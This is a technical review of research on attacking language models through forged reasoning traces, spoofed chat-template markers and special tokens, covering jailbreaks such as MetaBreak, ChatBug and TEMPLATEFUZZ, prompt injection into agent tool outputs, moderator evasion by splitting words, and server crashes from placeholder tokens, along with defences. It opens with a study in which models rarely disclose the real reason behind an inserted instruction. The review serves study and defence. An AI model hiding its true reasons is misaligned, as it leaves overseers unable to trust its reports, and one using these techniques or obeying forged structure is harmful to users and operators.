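Models also often fail to disclose text inserted into their real reasoning. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted instructions to leave an obvious item out of a list, such as Einstein from a list of the greatest scientists of the 20th century. Qwen3-8B normally included the obvious item 99.6% of the time, but only 7.8% of the time when the inserted text gave hatred of humans as the reason to omit it. When asked why it had left the item out, Qwen3-8B gave the real reason in 1.0% of cases, compared with 5.1% for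 DeepSeek-R1 and 17.9% for Qwen3-235B.

### Style and tags together

Ye and colleagues argue that models identify reasoning by its style and largely ignore the tags. Illendula and colleagues see their results as consistent with the claim about style, since text that sounded like reasoning worked and user-style text did not. But on MiniMax-M2.5, the attack needed both style and tags to work often. Reasoning in the model's own style worked 42% to 50% of the time with tags and 8% to 10% of the time without them, while user-style text did not work even with tags.

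These findings are compatible if style and tags both count as evidence that a passage is the model's own reasoning. If tags multiplied the odds of success by eight, roughly as they did with MiniMax-M2.5's own reasoning, they would raise a success rate of 8% to 41%. If the style alone already succeeded 90% of the time, tags would raise the rate only to about 99%. If it succeeded 0.1% of the time, they would raise the rate to 0.8%, an increase that would probably go undetected in 50 runs. Tags would therefore matter most when the style is ambiguous. Ye and colleagues' measurements fit this idea, since wrong tags lowered their probe's readings somewhat without reversing them.

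This does not account for every difference. Ye and colleagues' untagged forgeries worked far more often on the earlier MiniMax-M2, but they were in a user's message and asked for harmful text. MiniMax-M2.5 read the forgery in a document and had to take actions, so the two tests differed in model version, role label, task and argument.

The Texas experiment also does not isolate the effect of style, because the copied reasoning contains the model's own plan and its decision to go ahead, whereas the user-style version contains only instructions. Illendula and colleagues acknowledge this problem. In *ChatInject* (2025), adding a short affirmative cue in thinking tags made a forged template more effective, but the cue introduced both words and tags.

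In a case study with DeepSeek-R1-0528, Hao and colleagues put the same text in three different places. The text was an angry first-person instruction to leave Lincoln out of a list of presidents. The model treated it as the user's wish when it was in the user's message, attributed it to "the assistant's think section" when it was in the system message, and called it "my own decision" when it was in the real thinking block. The text sounds nothing like the model's usual reasoning, so its style did little to make it pass as the model's own, and its position determined whose idea it seemed to be. The study tested only one question on one model.

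Researchers could settle the matter by testing a set of forged passages and a plainly worded version of each on the same models, with no tags, with tags encoded as ordinary text, and with tags encoded as reserved tokens. Illendula and colleagues do not say how their tags were encoded. Common default settings would likely have encoded them as reserved tokens, and documentation for GLM-5.2 in Modular's *max.pipelines.architectures.glm5_1* lists a separate token number for each thinking tag. Zhan and colleagues found that the encoding matters much more on GLM-4.5 than on Qwen3-8B, a difference similar to the one in the customer-records experiment.

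### Why stripping tags is an incomplete defence

An operator can delete thinking tags from every document before the agent reads it. The results for MiniMax-M2.5's own reasoning suggest that this would prevent about four in five successful attacks, so it is worth doing. But attacks would still succeed 8% to 10% of the time, and an attacker can try again by planting more documents. On Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, removing the tags did not help. Deletion also damages harmless documents that quote the tags, such as programming guides.

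Encoding the tags as ordinary text would preserve those documents, but Hugging Face's option for this works only on tokens declared special. Neither thinking tag is declared special in a list of Qwen tokens in the forum thread *How to understand the special tokens?*. Assistant messages need the same protection if clients can write them. When such a message has no separate reasoning field, the GLM-5.3 and MiniMax-M2.5 templates treat any text before a closing tag as the model's reasoning.

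Illendula and colleagues recommend catching untagged attacks with a classifier that flags outside text written in the deployed model's reasoning style. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes a related filter for the notes an agent stores between tasks. The filter looks for signs such as frequent stock phrases about established procedure, claims of perfect past results, and openings that match a small set of templates. An attacker who copies the target's real reasoning could avoid most of these signs. A stricter filter might block legitimate notes from other agents, which can sound just like reasoning.

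The attacker in the agent experiment knew which model would read the document and could run that model to collect its reasoning. Illendula and colleagues therefore advise organisations not to reveal which models they use. Secrecy would help only partly, because GLM-5.2's tagged reasoning still worked on MiniMax-M2.5 in 14% to 20% of runs.

Illendula and colleagues also recommend checking both the reasoning and the answer for private data, auditing tool calls, and flagging actions that do not fit the job, such as opening a new network connection while summarising a document. Limiting permissions is even more reliable, because a summarising agent that cannot open outside connections or change shared code cannot complete either malicious task, even if it mistakes the attacker's text for its own reasoning. A chatbot that receives only the logged-in customer's record similarly cannot leak anyone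 else's data.

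## Special tokens in hosted services and serving software

Stripping tags from a document before an agent reads it is one way to keep outside text from being interpreted as structure. Hosted services also rely on the template around the user's text, filters for special tokens, moderation models, and the engine that runs the model. Researchers have bypassed each of these defenses. Software updates fix some of the flaws they found, but others come from the model's training.

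### Early attacks on the chat template

*ChatBug* (2024) points out that a chat template requires the model, but not its users, to follow a rigid format. A model that learned to refuse harmful requests in one format may answer the same requests in another. ChatBug's "format mismatch" attack changes or omits the template's markers. Its "message overflow" attack ends the user's message with a forged assistant header and the first words of a compliant reply. Templates are usually public, so neither attack needs the model's weights.

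Virtual Context, another attack from 2024, also disguises part of the prompt as the model's reply. According to *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025), Virtual Context encodes the forged exchange, so the model has to decode it first. *SoK* (2026), a taxonomy of prompt injection, classifies both forged template tokens and plain-text role labels as "structural spoofing", in which text gains authority by looking like part of the system's own prompt structure.

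### Forged replies and the service's own template

MetaBreak is a set of techniques for getting forged structure through a hosted service. Its developers ran four open models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on their own server, sent them 440 harmful requests from the SorryBench benchmark, and then added the defences that a service might use.

The first obstacle is the template, which the service uses to add a genuine assistant header after every user message, even when the user has forged the start of a reply. The input then contains two assistant messages in a row, a pattern that may never have appeared in training, and the model often does not continue the forged one. MetaBreak gets around this by including several short forged replies, so that the service's header looks like one more in the series.

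| Method | Average success on the four models |
|---|---|
| Harmful request alone | 28.0% |
| ChatBug, format mismatch | 25.6% |
| ChatBug, message overflow | 29.0% |
| Virtual Context | 34.7% |
| MetaBreak | 62.0% |
| MetaBreak with random ordinary tokens instead of special ones | 28.6% |
| Forcing the model's first words (requires control of the server) | 66.3% |

The service's template was enough to stop message overflow. A user who disguised the header achieved almost as much as someone who controls the server. The result with random tokens shows that the special tokens were essential. MetaBreak's success rate ranged from 45% on Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 to 87% on Llama-3.3.

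Two jailbreaks that don't use special tokens had similar scores. PAP, which rewrites the request as a persuasive argument, succeeded 56.8% of the time, and GPTFuzzer, which evolves a prompt through repeated changes, succeeded 61.6% of the time. But a manual check of 50 MetaBreak replies found that the automatic judge was wrong about 16% of those it marked as successes and 20% of those it marked as failures. Because it marked more successes than failures, correcting for both errors gives MetaBreak a rate of about 60%, whereas Zhu, Xiang and colleagues conclude that the true rate is higher than the score. The same correction lowers GPTFuzzer to about 52% and PAP to about 34%, although each estimate depends on only 50 replies.

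The benchmark also includes fairly mild requests. MetaBreak did especially well on false advertising and legal advice, such as drafting a lease. In 39% of the 190 failures the researchers examined, the model continued the forged reply but gave only harmless advice.

### Moderation models

Many services use a second, usually smaller model to check each request before it reaches the main one. MetaBreak inserts special tokens into sensitive words. The smaller model often fails to recognise the split words, while the main model can still reconstruct them.

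| Moderator | Requests flagged, words intact | Requests flagged, words split | Successful jailbreaks, words split |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 80.2% | 19.4% | 51.5% |
| PromptGuard | 78.4% | 38.2% | 40.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 57.8% | 14.9% | 59.7% |

The paper gives the last two success rates in the opposite order, almost certainly by mistake. That order would mean GPTFuzzer succeeded 34% of the time against PromptGuard, even though PromptGuard flagged every GPTFuzzer prompt.

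Attacks that did not split words had an average success rate of 20.6% across the three moderators, so moderation stopped most of these simpler attacks. The experiment covered only moderators that check requests. A service that also checks the model's answers might catch more attacks, although the researchers argue that an attacker could have the model encode its answer.

### Why deleting special tokens is not enough

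A service could delete every special token that a user types. This reduced MetaBreak's success rate to 26.4%, about the same as for the harmful request alone. MetaBreak then replaced the special tokens with ordinary ones, which the filter does not delete.

They chose the replacements by comparing vectors, because two tokens with similar vectors should affect the model similarly. The usual measure of similarity compares only the directions of two vectors. It worked poorly on some models because the vectors for special tokens are often much shorter than the others. In Llama-3.3, their average length is 0.006, compared with 0.816 for ordinary tokens. The researchers therefore used the straight-line distance between two vectors u and v, which depends on both direction and length:

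d(u, v) = √((u₁ − v₁)² + (u₂ − v₂)² + …)

Using the nearest ordinary tokens restored success to about its level without the filter, but the match had to be close. On Phi-4, lowering the similarity score from 83.1% to 77.1% reduced success by 33.9 percentage points.

The researchers explain this by saying that the replacements keep the function of the originals. That explanation cannot be complete, because in three of the four models a single ordinary token replaced both an opening and a closing marker, so the token alone doesn't distinguish the two. The model may distinguish them using the role names and the repeated pattern, with the replacement indicating only that there is a boundary.

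Encoding typed markers as ordinary text wouldn't stop this attack either, because the replacements are already ordinary tokens. But the attack requires the model's vectors, so it works only on models with public weights.

### Results on live services

The replacement attack was demonstrated only in the laboratory because the chat services in the study did not filter out special tokens. The researchers asked models on Poe and HuggingChat to repeat a word with a special token in the middle. A service that deleted the token would have returned the word intact, but both gave abnormal replies.

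| Service | Model | Request alone | MetaBreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poe | Llama-3.1-405B | 13.6% | 94.1% |
| Poe | Qwen-2.5-72B | 21.4% | 50.7% |
| Poe | Gemma-2-27B | 14.3% | 47.5% |
| Poe | Phi-4 | 21.4% | 39.8% |
| HuggingChat | Llama-3.3-70B | 38.2% | 71.8% |
| OpenAI API | GPT-4.1 | 23.4% | 55.5% |
| Anthropic API | Claude Opus 4 | 23.6% | 59.1% |

The paper describes these results as consistent with those from the laboratory, which is true of Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 but not of Phi-4, where success fell from 69.8% to 39.8%.

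The attacks on GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 contained no special tokens, so a token filter would have had nothing to remove. The researchers sent the forged replies as assistant messages, which the APIs accepted, and the providers' software added the real tokens.

The paper mentions no response from any of the services. Kien Do of TrendAI Research reports that OpenAI, AWS Bedrock and Anthropic (for Claude 4.6) now block assistant messages from callers at the API, but other providers still accept them. In Do's tests, the success rate of a related prefill attack ranged from 0.5% on GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Do recommends checking the order of messages, which would stop a caller from writing the start of the model's answer. But applications normally send earlier replies back with each request, so a check on order alone would still let a caller make up earlier replies.

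### Crashing the server with a placeholder

Special tokens control the serving engine as well as the model. A model that accepts images or video has placeholder tokens that mark where the media belongs in the prompt. Ding, Xu and colleagues showed in *Token Injection* (Black Hat Europe, 2025) that a short text message spelling out these placeholders can crash the engine. The tokenizer turns the characters into real placeholders, but the request contains no image or video to go with them.

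The result depended on the engine:

- **vLLM**, running a Qwen model, counts the video placeholders and then looks up each video's dimensions in a list. The list is empty, so the lookup fails with an error that the program does not handle.
- **TensorRT-LLM**, NVIDIA's engine, has a similar fault. The first request corrupts the engine's record of its work, and the second crashes the process that runs the graphics processor.
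- **Ollama**, running Gemma 3, reads memory outside the area it should use, and the operating system stops it.

One engine can serve hundreds of people, so a single message may cut off everyone else. The Black Hat talk summary *Token Injection* (2025) also lists Google Vertex AI, Azure AI Foundry, NVIDIA NIM and OpenRouter among the affected platforms. Ding and colleagues then looked for more serious flaws, such as a way to read or change other users' conversations. Their automated search found none, but they had no access to the services' code and say the question needs deeper research.

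They had reported the faults in July and August 2025. Their slides list these responses:

| Software or company | Response |
|---|---|
| Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, vLLM | Fixed |
| Meta | Affects only the sender |
| MLX | Not a vulnerability |
| SGLang, TensorRT-LLM, Ollama, Hugging Face's TGI | None |

The public record for vLLM came later. GitLab's *vLLM Vulnerable to Remote DoS via Special-Token Placeholders* (2026) is dated May 5, 2026 and lists the fault as CVE-2026-44222. A 2026 record with the same title in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities, lists every release from 0.6.1 to 0.19.1 as affected and 0.20.0 as the first fixed version. Operators who relied on the word "fixed" in the slides may therefore have remained exposed for months. In some deployments, the crashed process stays down until someone restarts it. The record rates the severity as 6.5 out of 10, because the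 fault can make a server unavailable but does not expose or alter data.

vLLM had another fault in its template handling. OSV's *vLLM vulnerable to DoS via large Chat Completion or Tokenization requests* (2025) describes how a client could overload the server through the template settings in a request, which the software used before checking them properly.

Both faults are ordinary programming errors that an engine can avoid by checking its inputs, whatever model it runs. Preventing typed placeholders from becoming real ones would be a broader solution. But Ding and colleagues found that Hugging Face's tokenizer option for this is off in almost all open models, and that serving frameworks fail to start when it is on.

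### Template engines and HTML escaping

Applications often build their prompts with template software designed for web pages, such as Handlebars, the default prompt format in Microsoft's Semantic Kernel. A developer writes the fixed instructions and leaves a slot for outside text, such as a support ticket. By default, Handlebars escapes that text, replacing characters that have a special meaning in HTML with harmless codes, but the developer can choose to insert the text raw.

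In *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts*, Rashidi (2026) examined whether escaping also protects a prompt. The first part of the study, which needed no model, found that Handlebars rewrites angle brackets but leaves square brackets, colons and the hash signs of Markdown headings unchanged. Escaping therefore breaks the role markers of Llama 3 and of ChatML, the format Qwen uses, but does not affect a forged turn that starts with a role name and a colon.

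The second part ran 5,760 trials on four models and cost $1.63 in total. Each of the 16 scenarios had a legitimate task, a secret in the instructions, and a slot that the attacker controlled. In one version, the attacker tried to make the model drop its task and print a code word, and in the other, the attacker tried to make it reveal the secret.

| Model | Code word, raw | Code word, escaped | Secret, raw | Secret, escaped |
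|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 97% | 91% | 33% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68% | 54% | 13% | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 96% | 94% | 35% | 29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The choice of model mattered far more than escaping. GPT-4o mini shows most clearly which markers escaping affects. These are its results for the code word:

| Markers in the template and the attack | Marker types left intact by escaping | Success, raw | Success, escaped |
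|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not applicable | 88% | 90% |
| Role names with a colon | All | 100% | 100% |
| Markdown headings | All | 88% | 88% |
| Llama 2 | One third | 33% | 0% |
| ChatML | None | 15% | 10% |
| Llama 3 | None | 56% | 12% |
| XML-style tags | None | 94% | 75% |

Escaping helped where the static analysis predicted it would. The smaller differences are weak evidence because each cell covers only 16 scenarios, and running them three times gave nearly identical results and so added little information.

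In the first row, an instruction with no markers succeeded about nine times in ten, so escaping markers would often fail to stop an attacker. Some of the difference between rows may come from the developer's markers, because each test used the same style of marker for the trusted instructions as for the attack. The Llama 3 and ChatML markers may have helped the model identify where the trusted instructions ended.

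Rashidi sent the whole prompt as one user message, so the markers probably reached the models as ordinary text. Escaping would probably make more difference on a server that turns the markers into reserved tokens. Rashidi also did not take the simple precaution of sending the trusted instructions in a separate system message. Rashidi advises leaving escaping on, neutralising the markers that the application's own format uses, and keeping instructions and data in separate channels.

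### Refusals that depend on the layout

The remaining weakness is in the model. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested how much refusals depend on the exact template by fuzzing it, which means making many automatic changes and keeping the ones that work. Their program changes the system message, the earlier conversation, the role names, the markers between messages, and the opening of the model's reply, using replacements written by another language model. The search favours templates that produce more harmful answers without making the model worse at general-knowledge questions.

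The researchers tested twelve open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 520 harmful requests. With the normal template, eleven of the models answered fewer than 3% of the requests. With the best altered template for each model, the models answered 90.5% on average. The average was 98.2% when a request counted as answered if any of the best five templates worked. Accuracy on the general questions fell by only 1.1% on average.

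Changing one part at a time on Llama-2-7B, which refused every request under its own template, gave these results for the best of 100 attempts:

| Part changed | Success |
|---|---|
| Role names | 27.3% |
| System message | 28.8% |
| Markers between messages | 55.2% |
| Opening of the reply | 55.6% |
| Earlier conversation | 60.4% |
| All five | 95.6% |

Some of these changes add harmful instructions or a compliant opening, so their success is unsurprising. The result for the markers is more informative because changing them is not meant to alter the messages. It suggests that Llama-2-7B's refusals depended partly on the tokens around the request.

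Shen and colleagues also found ChatBug more effective than the MetaBreak study did. In their tests, its best variant succeeded about 43% of the time on average, but 22% on the six larger models. The MetaBreak study used mostly large models, which may explain part of the difference. ChatBug's changes were also more damaging. Deleting the template made Llama-3-8B answer 67% of the harmful requests but lowered its accuracy on general questions by 30%.

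Outsiders can't edit a commercial model's template, so the researchers pasted altered templates into ordinary prompts for five such models. The paper reports an average success rate of 90%, again counting success with any of five templates. The single best template for each model averaged 63%, ranging from 40% on Qwen-Plus to 100% on DeepSeek-Reasoner. The paper gives no success rate for the same requests without a template. The pasted text could also contain invented conversations and malicious instructions, so the test doesn't show how much the markers contributed.

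Shen and colleagues notified affected developers, including Meta and Alibaba, three months before publishing, but do not mention any response. They suggest, but have not tested, training models on many different templates so that refusals depend less on any one template.

### What a patch can fix

Software updates can remove some of these faults completely and others only in part:

| Fault | Remedy in software | What remains |
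|---|---|---|
| A placeholder crashes the engine | Check that the media exists | Nothing, once the operator updates |
| Callers write the model's reply | Reject such messages at the API | Invented earlier replies, if the API accepts them |
| Typed markers become reserved tokens | Encode them as ordinary text | Fake markers and ordinary tokens with similar vectors |
| Escaping misses the prompt's markers | Neutralise the markers actually in use | Instructions without markers |
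| Refusals depend on the template | None; the model needs different training | The weakness itself, until retraining |

A single attack can involve both kinds of fault. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) describes Phantom, a program that searches for forged templates that work across different models. It succeeded 79.76% of the time on average against seven closed-source agents on AgentDojo. The researchers also found a flaw in how leading open-source frameworks implement the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, and used a web page to gain extra privileges on the cloud platform Agentbay. The framework flaw has a CVE number, and the researchers report that all the vulnerabilities they disclosed were confirmed. Fixing the frameworks and the platform would close those routes, but an agent that obeys forged templates could still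 follow one that arrives through another tool.

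## The same marker as a reserved token and as ordinary text

Before Phantom, *ChatInject* measured how much a forged chat template helps an attacker who can write into a tool's output. The attacker's text had two parts: a line telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions, and a malicious instruction. As plain text, this attack succeeded 5.18% of the time on AgentDojo, averaged over six open models. With the first part inside system-message markers and the second inside user-message markers, the average rose to 32.05%. On InjecAgent, it rose from 15.13% to 45.90%.

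A forged marker might help an attack because the model recognises its spelling, or because the model responds to the reserved token that the tokenizer produces from that spelling. *ChatInject* respelled the markers with Unicode characters that look almost the same, and attack success on Qwen3-235B fell from 54.8% to 17.5%, the same rate as for plain text. This hints that the reserved token matters, but the new characters changed the spelling as well as the tokens, so the test doesn't separate the two explanations.

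Zhan and colleagues compared the marker as a reserved token with the same marker as ordinary text by keeping every character the same and changing only the token IDs. This requires control of the tokenizer, so they ran open-weight models on their own servers.

### Three versions of one attack

The main experiment used 400 InjecAgent cases for each of two attacker goals: getting the agent to call a harmful tool ("direct harm") and getting the user's data ("data stealing"). The attacker's text, placed in a tool's output, uses four reserved tokens to end that output, open a system message containing the malicious instruction, and then start a new user message. An attack succeeds if the model's next output includes a call to the attacker's tool.

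Each case came in several versions:

| Version | Forged markers | Extra tokens compared with Reserved |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | Reserved tokens | None |
| Split | The same characters as ordinary tokens | 7 to 33 |
| Matched | Reserved tokens | As many as in Split, from breaking up ordinary words |
| Plaintext | None; role names in plain words | Not matched |

Comparing Reserved with Split would not be enough. Splitting a marker removes the reserved token, but it also makes the prompt longer and divides it differently, which can affect a model even when the text is unchanged. Matched controls for this by adding the same number of tokens elsewhere in the tool output. The effect of the reserved token is then the identity gap, where each term is an attack success rate:

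identity gap = success in Matched − success in Split

Matched splits words into pieces that the tokenizer does not normally produce, whereas the ordinary tokens in Split are the tokenizer's standard ones. If the model handles these unusual pieces poorly, the success rate in Matched will be lower and the gap will look smaller than it is.

Zhan and colleagues ran each experiment three to five times because some outcomes changed between runs even at the most deterministic setting. They accepted a gap as real only if it was statistically significant in every run.

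### From 98% to 40% with the same text

Llama-3.1-8B shows the effect most clearly. The direct-harm attack succeeded in 98.2% of cases with reserved tokens and 97.8% in the Matched version, so the extra tokens made almost no difference. When the same characters reached the model as ordinary tokens, the rate was 39.7%. The identity gap between the Matched and ordinary-token versions is 58.2 points before rounding, or about 233 of the 400 cases.

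| Model | Goal | Plaintext | Split | Matched | Reserved | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
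| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

On Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B, the split template did worse than plain text with no template. An attacker who copies either model's template therefore gains a lot if the server produces reserved tokens and loses a little if it does not.

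The extra tokens in Matched usually fell about 25 tokens before the first marker, so disruption right beside the marker could still have explained part of the gap. Zhan and colleagues tested this by adding the tokens just before or just after the marker. The only sizable effect was on Llama-3.1-8B, where breaking up the words just after the marker lowered success on direct harm by 14.5 points, which still left a gap of 44.1 points. Repeating the comparison with different software for running the models gave similar results, including a gap of 55.0 points on both Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B.

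### Why Qwen3 responds to the spelling

On Qwen3-8B the markers worked nearly as well in ordinary tokens. To see whether this model was recognising the spelling, Zhan and colleagues capitalised the first letter of each split marker, which left the number of tokens unchanged. Success fell by 39.1 points on Qwen3-8B and changed by less than 10 on every other model. On Qwen3-8B, attacks without reserved tokens worked better the more closely their markers resembled the real ones. On Llama-3.1-8B the order was reversed:

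| Forged markers, all in ordinary tokens | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain role names | 20.4% | 52.0% |
| A misspelled marker of the same length | 39.6% | 46.1% |
| The real marker's spelling | 74.7% | 40.2% |

The size of Qwen3's gap depends on what the forged block contains. The gap was 18.8 points when the block ended with a short promise from the assistant to obey. It disappeared when the block faked the end of the tool call and then a new user request, because every version succeeded about 94% of the time. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same two blocks gave gaps of 61.5 and 54.6 points.

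The gap also grew when Zhan and colleagues turned off Qwen3's reasoning with the template setting that writes an empty thinking block. These are the direct-harm results from a run that tested both settings on the same cases:

| Reasoning | Reserved | Matched | Split | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 84.3% | 83.5% | 74.7% | 8.8 |
| Off | 86.8% | 85.5% | 35.7% | 49.8 |

Attacks with reserved tokens did not need the model's reasoning, but attacks with ordinary tokens succeeded less than half as often without it. This fits Zhan and colleagues' view that ordinary tokens leave the model to infer the new turn from the text. Reasoning gives it a chance to do this. With reasoning off, the share of Split replies with no tool call rose from 25% to 64%. Success in Reserved and Matched rose slightly, so the setting did not make the model worse at calling tools in general.

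Qwen3-32B showed a weaker version of the same pattern, with the gap growing from 17.6 to 34.7 points. On GLM-4.5, the gap changed by only 2 to 4 points. With reasoning on, split attacks on GLM-4.5 already succeeded only about 12% of the time, so the rate could not fall much further.

An operator who turns off Qwen3's reasoning therefore gains more from encoding typed markers as ordinary text. Turning off reasoning alone does not protect against this attack.

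### Replacing the marker's vector

Because a model receives only the vector that a token number selects, the effect of a reserved token has to come from its vector. The open question is what other vectors would have the same effect. Zhan and colleagues kept the Reserved version of each prompt and replaced only the vectors at the marker positions. The prompt's length and all other vectors stayed the same. These are the success rates on all 510 direct-harm cases:

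| Vector at each marker position | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The marker's own | 84.1% | 98.2% |
| Another reserved token's | 86.9% | 96.1% |
| The nearest ordinary token's | 78.2% | 98.4% |
| The average of the ordinary tokens that spell the marker | 76.9% | 58.4% |
| For comparison: marker split into ordinary tokens | 78.2% | 39.8% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, the nearest ordinary token worked as well as the marker. The average of the marker's ordinary tokens did not, although it was also a single vector in the same position, so the attack depends on which vector is used. The Qwen3-8B results point the same way but are less informative, because only about six points separate Reserved from Split in this experiment.

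The most surprising results came from substituting other reserved tokens. The substitute normally marks the end of a text on Qwen3-8B and a call to a built-in tool on Llama-3.1-8B. Neither normally introduces a system message, yet the attack stayed at or near full strength with both. The models may be responding to something reserved tokens share, such as a general sign of a boundary, and using the role name next to the token to determine what comes next.

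Zhan and colleagues also tested whether ordinary tokens could together imitate the reserved token's vector. Qwen3's start-of-message marker can be spelled in ordinary tokens in 90 ways. They compared the spelling whose average vector was closest to the reserved one with a spelling of the same number of tokens whose average was farthest from it. The closest spelling did up to 17 points better on the Qwen3 models and no better on Llama-3.1-8B. Restoring the reserved token improved results by another 18 to 47 points across the three models.

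### Where the preference comes from

A base model has rarely or never seen a chat template. If reserved markers get their authority from later training on conversations, that authority should appear only after that training. Zhan and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned (chat) versions.

Base models do not reliably end a turn, so the researchers could not count their tool calls. Instead, they gave each model the prompt followed by the opening of a tool call, and read the scores (logits) that it assigned to the possible next tokens. The preference for the attacker's tool is a difference between two scores:

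m = logit(attacker's tool) − logit(user's tool)

The identity gap is then m in Matched minus m in Split:

| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.15 | 7.82 | 7.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | 0.68 | 1.14 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | 0.33 | 2.92 |

In all three pairs, training moved the gap towards the reserved marker. Two of the base models preferred the attacker's tool more strongly when the markers were ordinary text. The effect of the extra tokens did not change significantly in any pair, so training did not just make the models more sensitive to odd spellings.

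The size of these gaps is a poor predictor of how well an attack will work. A gap of 7.82 multiplies the odds of the attacker's tool over the user's by about 2,500, while Seed-OSS-36B's gap of 0.33 multiplies them by only 1.4. Yet in actual attacks, Seed-OSS-36B had a gap of 58.6 points, compared with 8.1 points for Qwen3-8B. Part of the mismatch may come from the test, which used the opening of a Qwen3 tool call for every model, although Seed-OSS-36B writes its calls differently. The experiment supports a claim only about the direction of the change, and only for three models.

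The direction of the result is consistent with Zhan and colleagues' explanation that this training uses reserved markers only at real boundaries. A developer could test that explanation directly by training two copies of a model and adding reserved markers to one copy's training data in places where they carry no authority.

### Why an earlier study found no effect

*Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, the paper that introduced Phantom, had already compared reserved and split markers on Qwen3-8B and found no difference. The researchers measured the probability that the model would make the attacker's tool call after various changes to the forged template:

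| Change to the forged template | Probability of the attacker's call |
|---|---|
| None | 100.00% |
| Markers split into single characters | 99.99% |
| Angle brackets replaced with HTML codes | 46.29% |
| Brackets removed | 0.05% |
| Whole template removed | 0.00% |

They concluded that the attack depends on text that looks like tags and not on particular special tokens.

Zhan and colleagues argue that this measurement was too close to its maximum to show the difference. They computed a similar probability on their own data and got almost the same result for Qwen3-8B, a fall from 99.998% to 99.860%. But when Qwen3-8B wrote its whole reply, the same split into single characters reduced successful attacks by 54 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probability fell from 95.52% to 55.72%.

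Both results can be true because they come from different measurements. In the reproduction, Zhan and colleagues supplied the opening of a tool call and checked which tool the model would name, so a model that would never have started a call can still count as choosing the attacker's tool. The original paper describes measuring the probability of the tool-call token, so the reproduction may not match it exactly. In either case, a value near 100% is a poor predictor of what the model does in a full reply.

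The Phantom experiment also used only cases where the forged template had worked and a plain instruction had failed. That does not explain the null result, because applying the same selection to Zhan and colleagues' data widened Qwen3-8B's gap from 8.1 to 12.8 points.

The earlier conclusion still holds in part. The measure fell when the researchers changed the brackets, so it could detect a large effect. Zhan and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B relies heavily on spelling. But it would be a mistake to apply a result from this model to Llama-3.1-8B or GLM-4.5.

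### Gaps on complete tasks

On AgentDojo, where the harmful result has to occur, the identity gaps on Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B were much smaller than on InjecAgent, while those on the Qwen3 models varied. Across 409 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task, the gap was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B, slightly more than on InjecAgent, and 6.8 points on Qwen3-32B. A second set of 224 combinations added the other two models and gave these gaps, in points:

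| Model | Banking | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.2 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.2 | 20.0 | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 14.6 | 15.3 | 3.5 |

All ten gaps are positive, and six were significant in every run. On Llama-3.1-8B and Seed-OSS-36B, the gaps are smaller than on InjecAgent, largely because the attacks seldom succeed on AgentDojo. Even with reserved tokens, the success rates on these two models were between 2.4% and 28.1%. The relative effect can be just as large. On the banking tasks, splitting the markers reduced success on Llama-3.1-8B from 22.5% to 6.7%, a fall of 70%, compared with 60% on InjecAgent.

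Yang, Jang and Lim (2026), in *Nameless Tokenization*, studied the same question on simpler tasks and found that the reserved token often adds little. Five models had to classify a text or answer a question about it, and an instruction at the end of the text told them to output a fixed string instead. With no markers, the models followed the instruction 62.4% of the time on average. Putting it in a forged user turn, with the markers written in ordinary tokens, raised this by 30.4 points to 92.8%. Using reserved tokens for the markers added another 7.1 points, bringing it to 99.9%. With a different wording of the instruction, the reserved token made almost no difference.

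The results for Llama-3.1-8B show why this does not contradict Zhan and colleagues:

| System message | No markers | Markers as ordinary text | Markers as reserved tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the task only | 63.5% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Also tells the model to ignore instructions in the text | 4.1% | 50.0% | 98.3% |

In the first row, ordinary text already succeeds almost every time, so a reserved token can add little. With a warning in the system message, the reserved token's success rate is 48.3 points higher than ordinary text's, close to the gap that Zhan and colleagues found on the same model. The warning did not produce this gap on every model, as it stopped nearly every attack on Gemma-4-31B and almost none on gpt-oss-20b.

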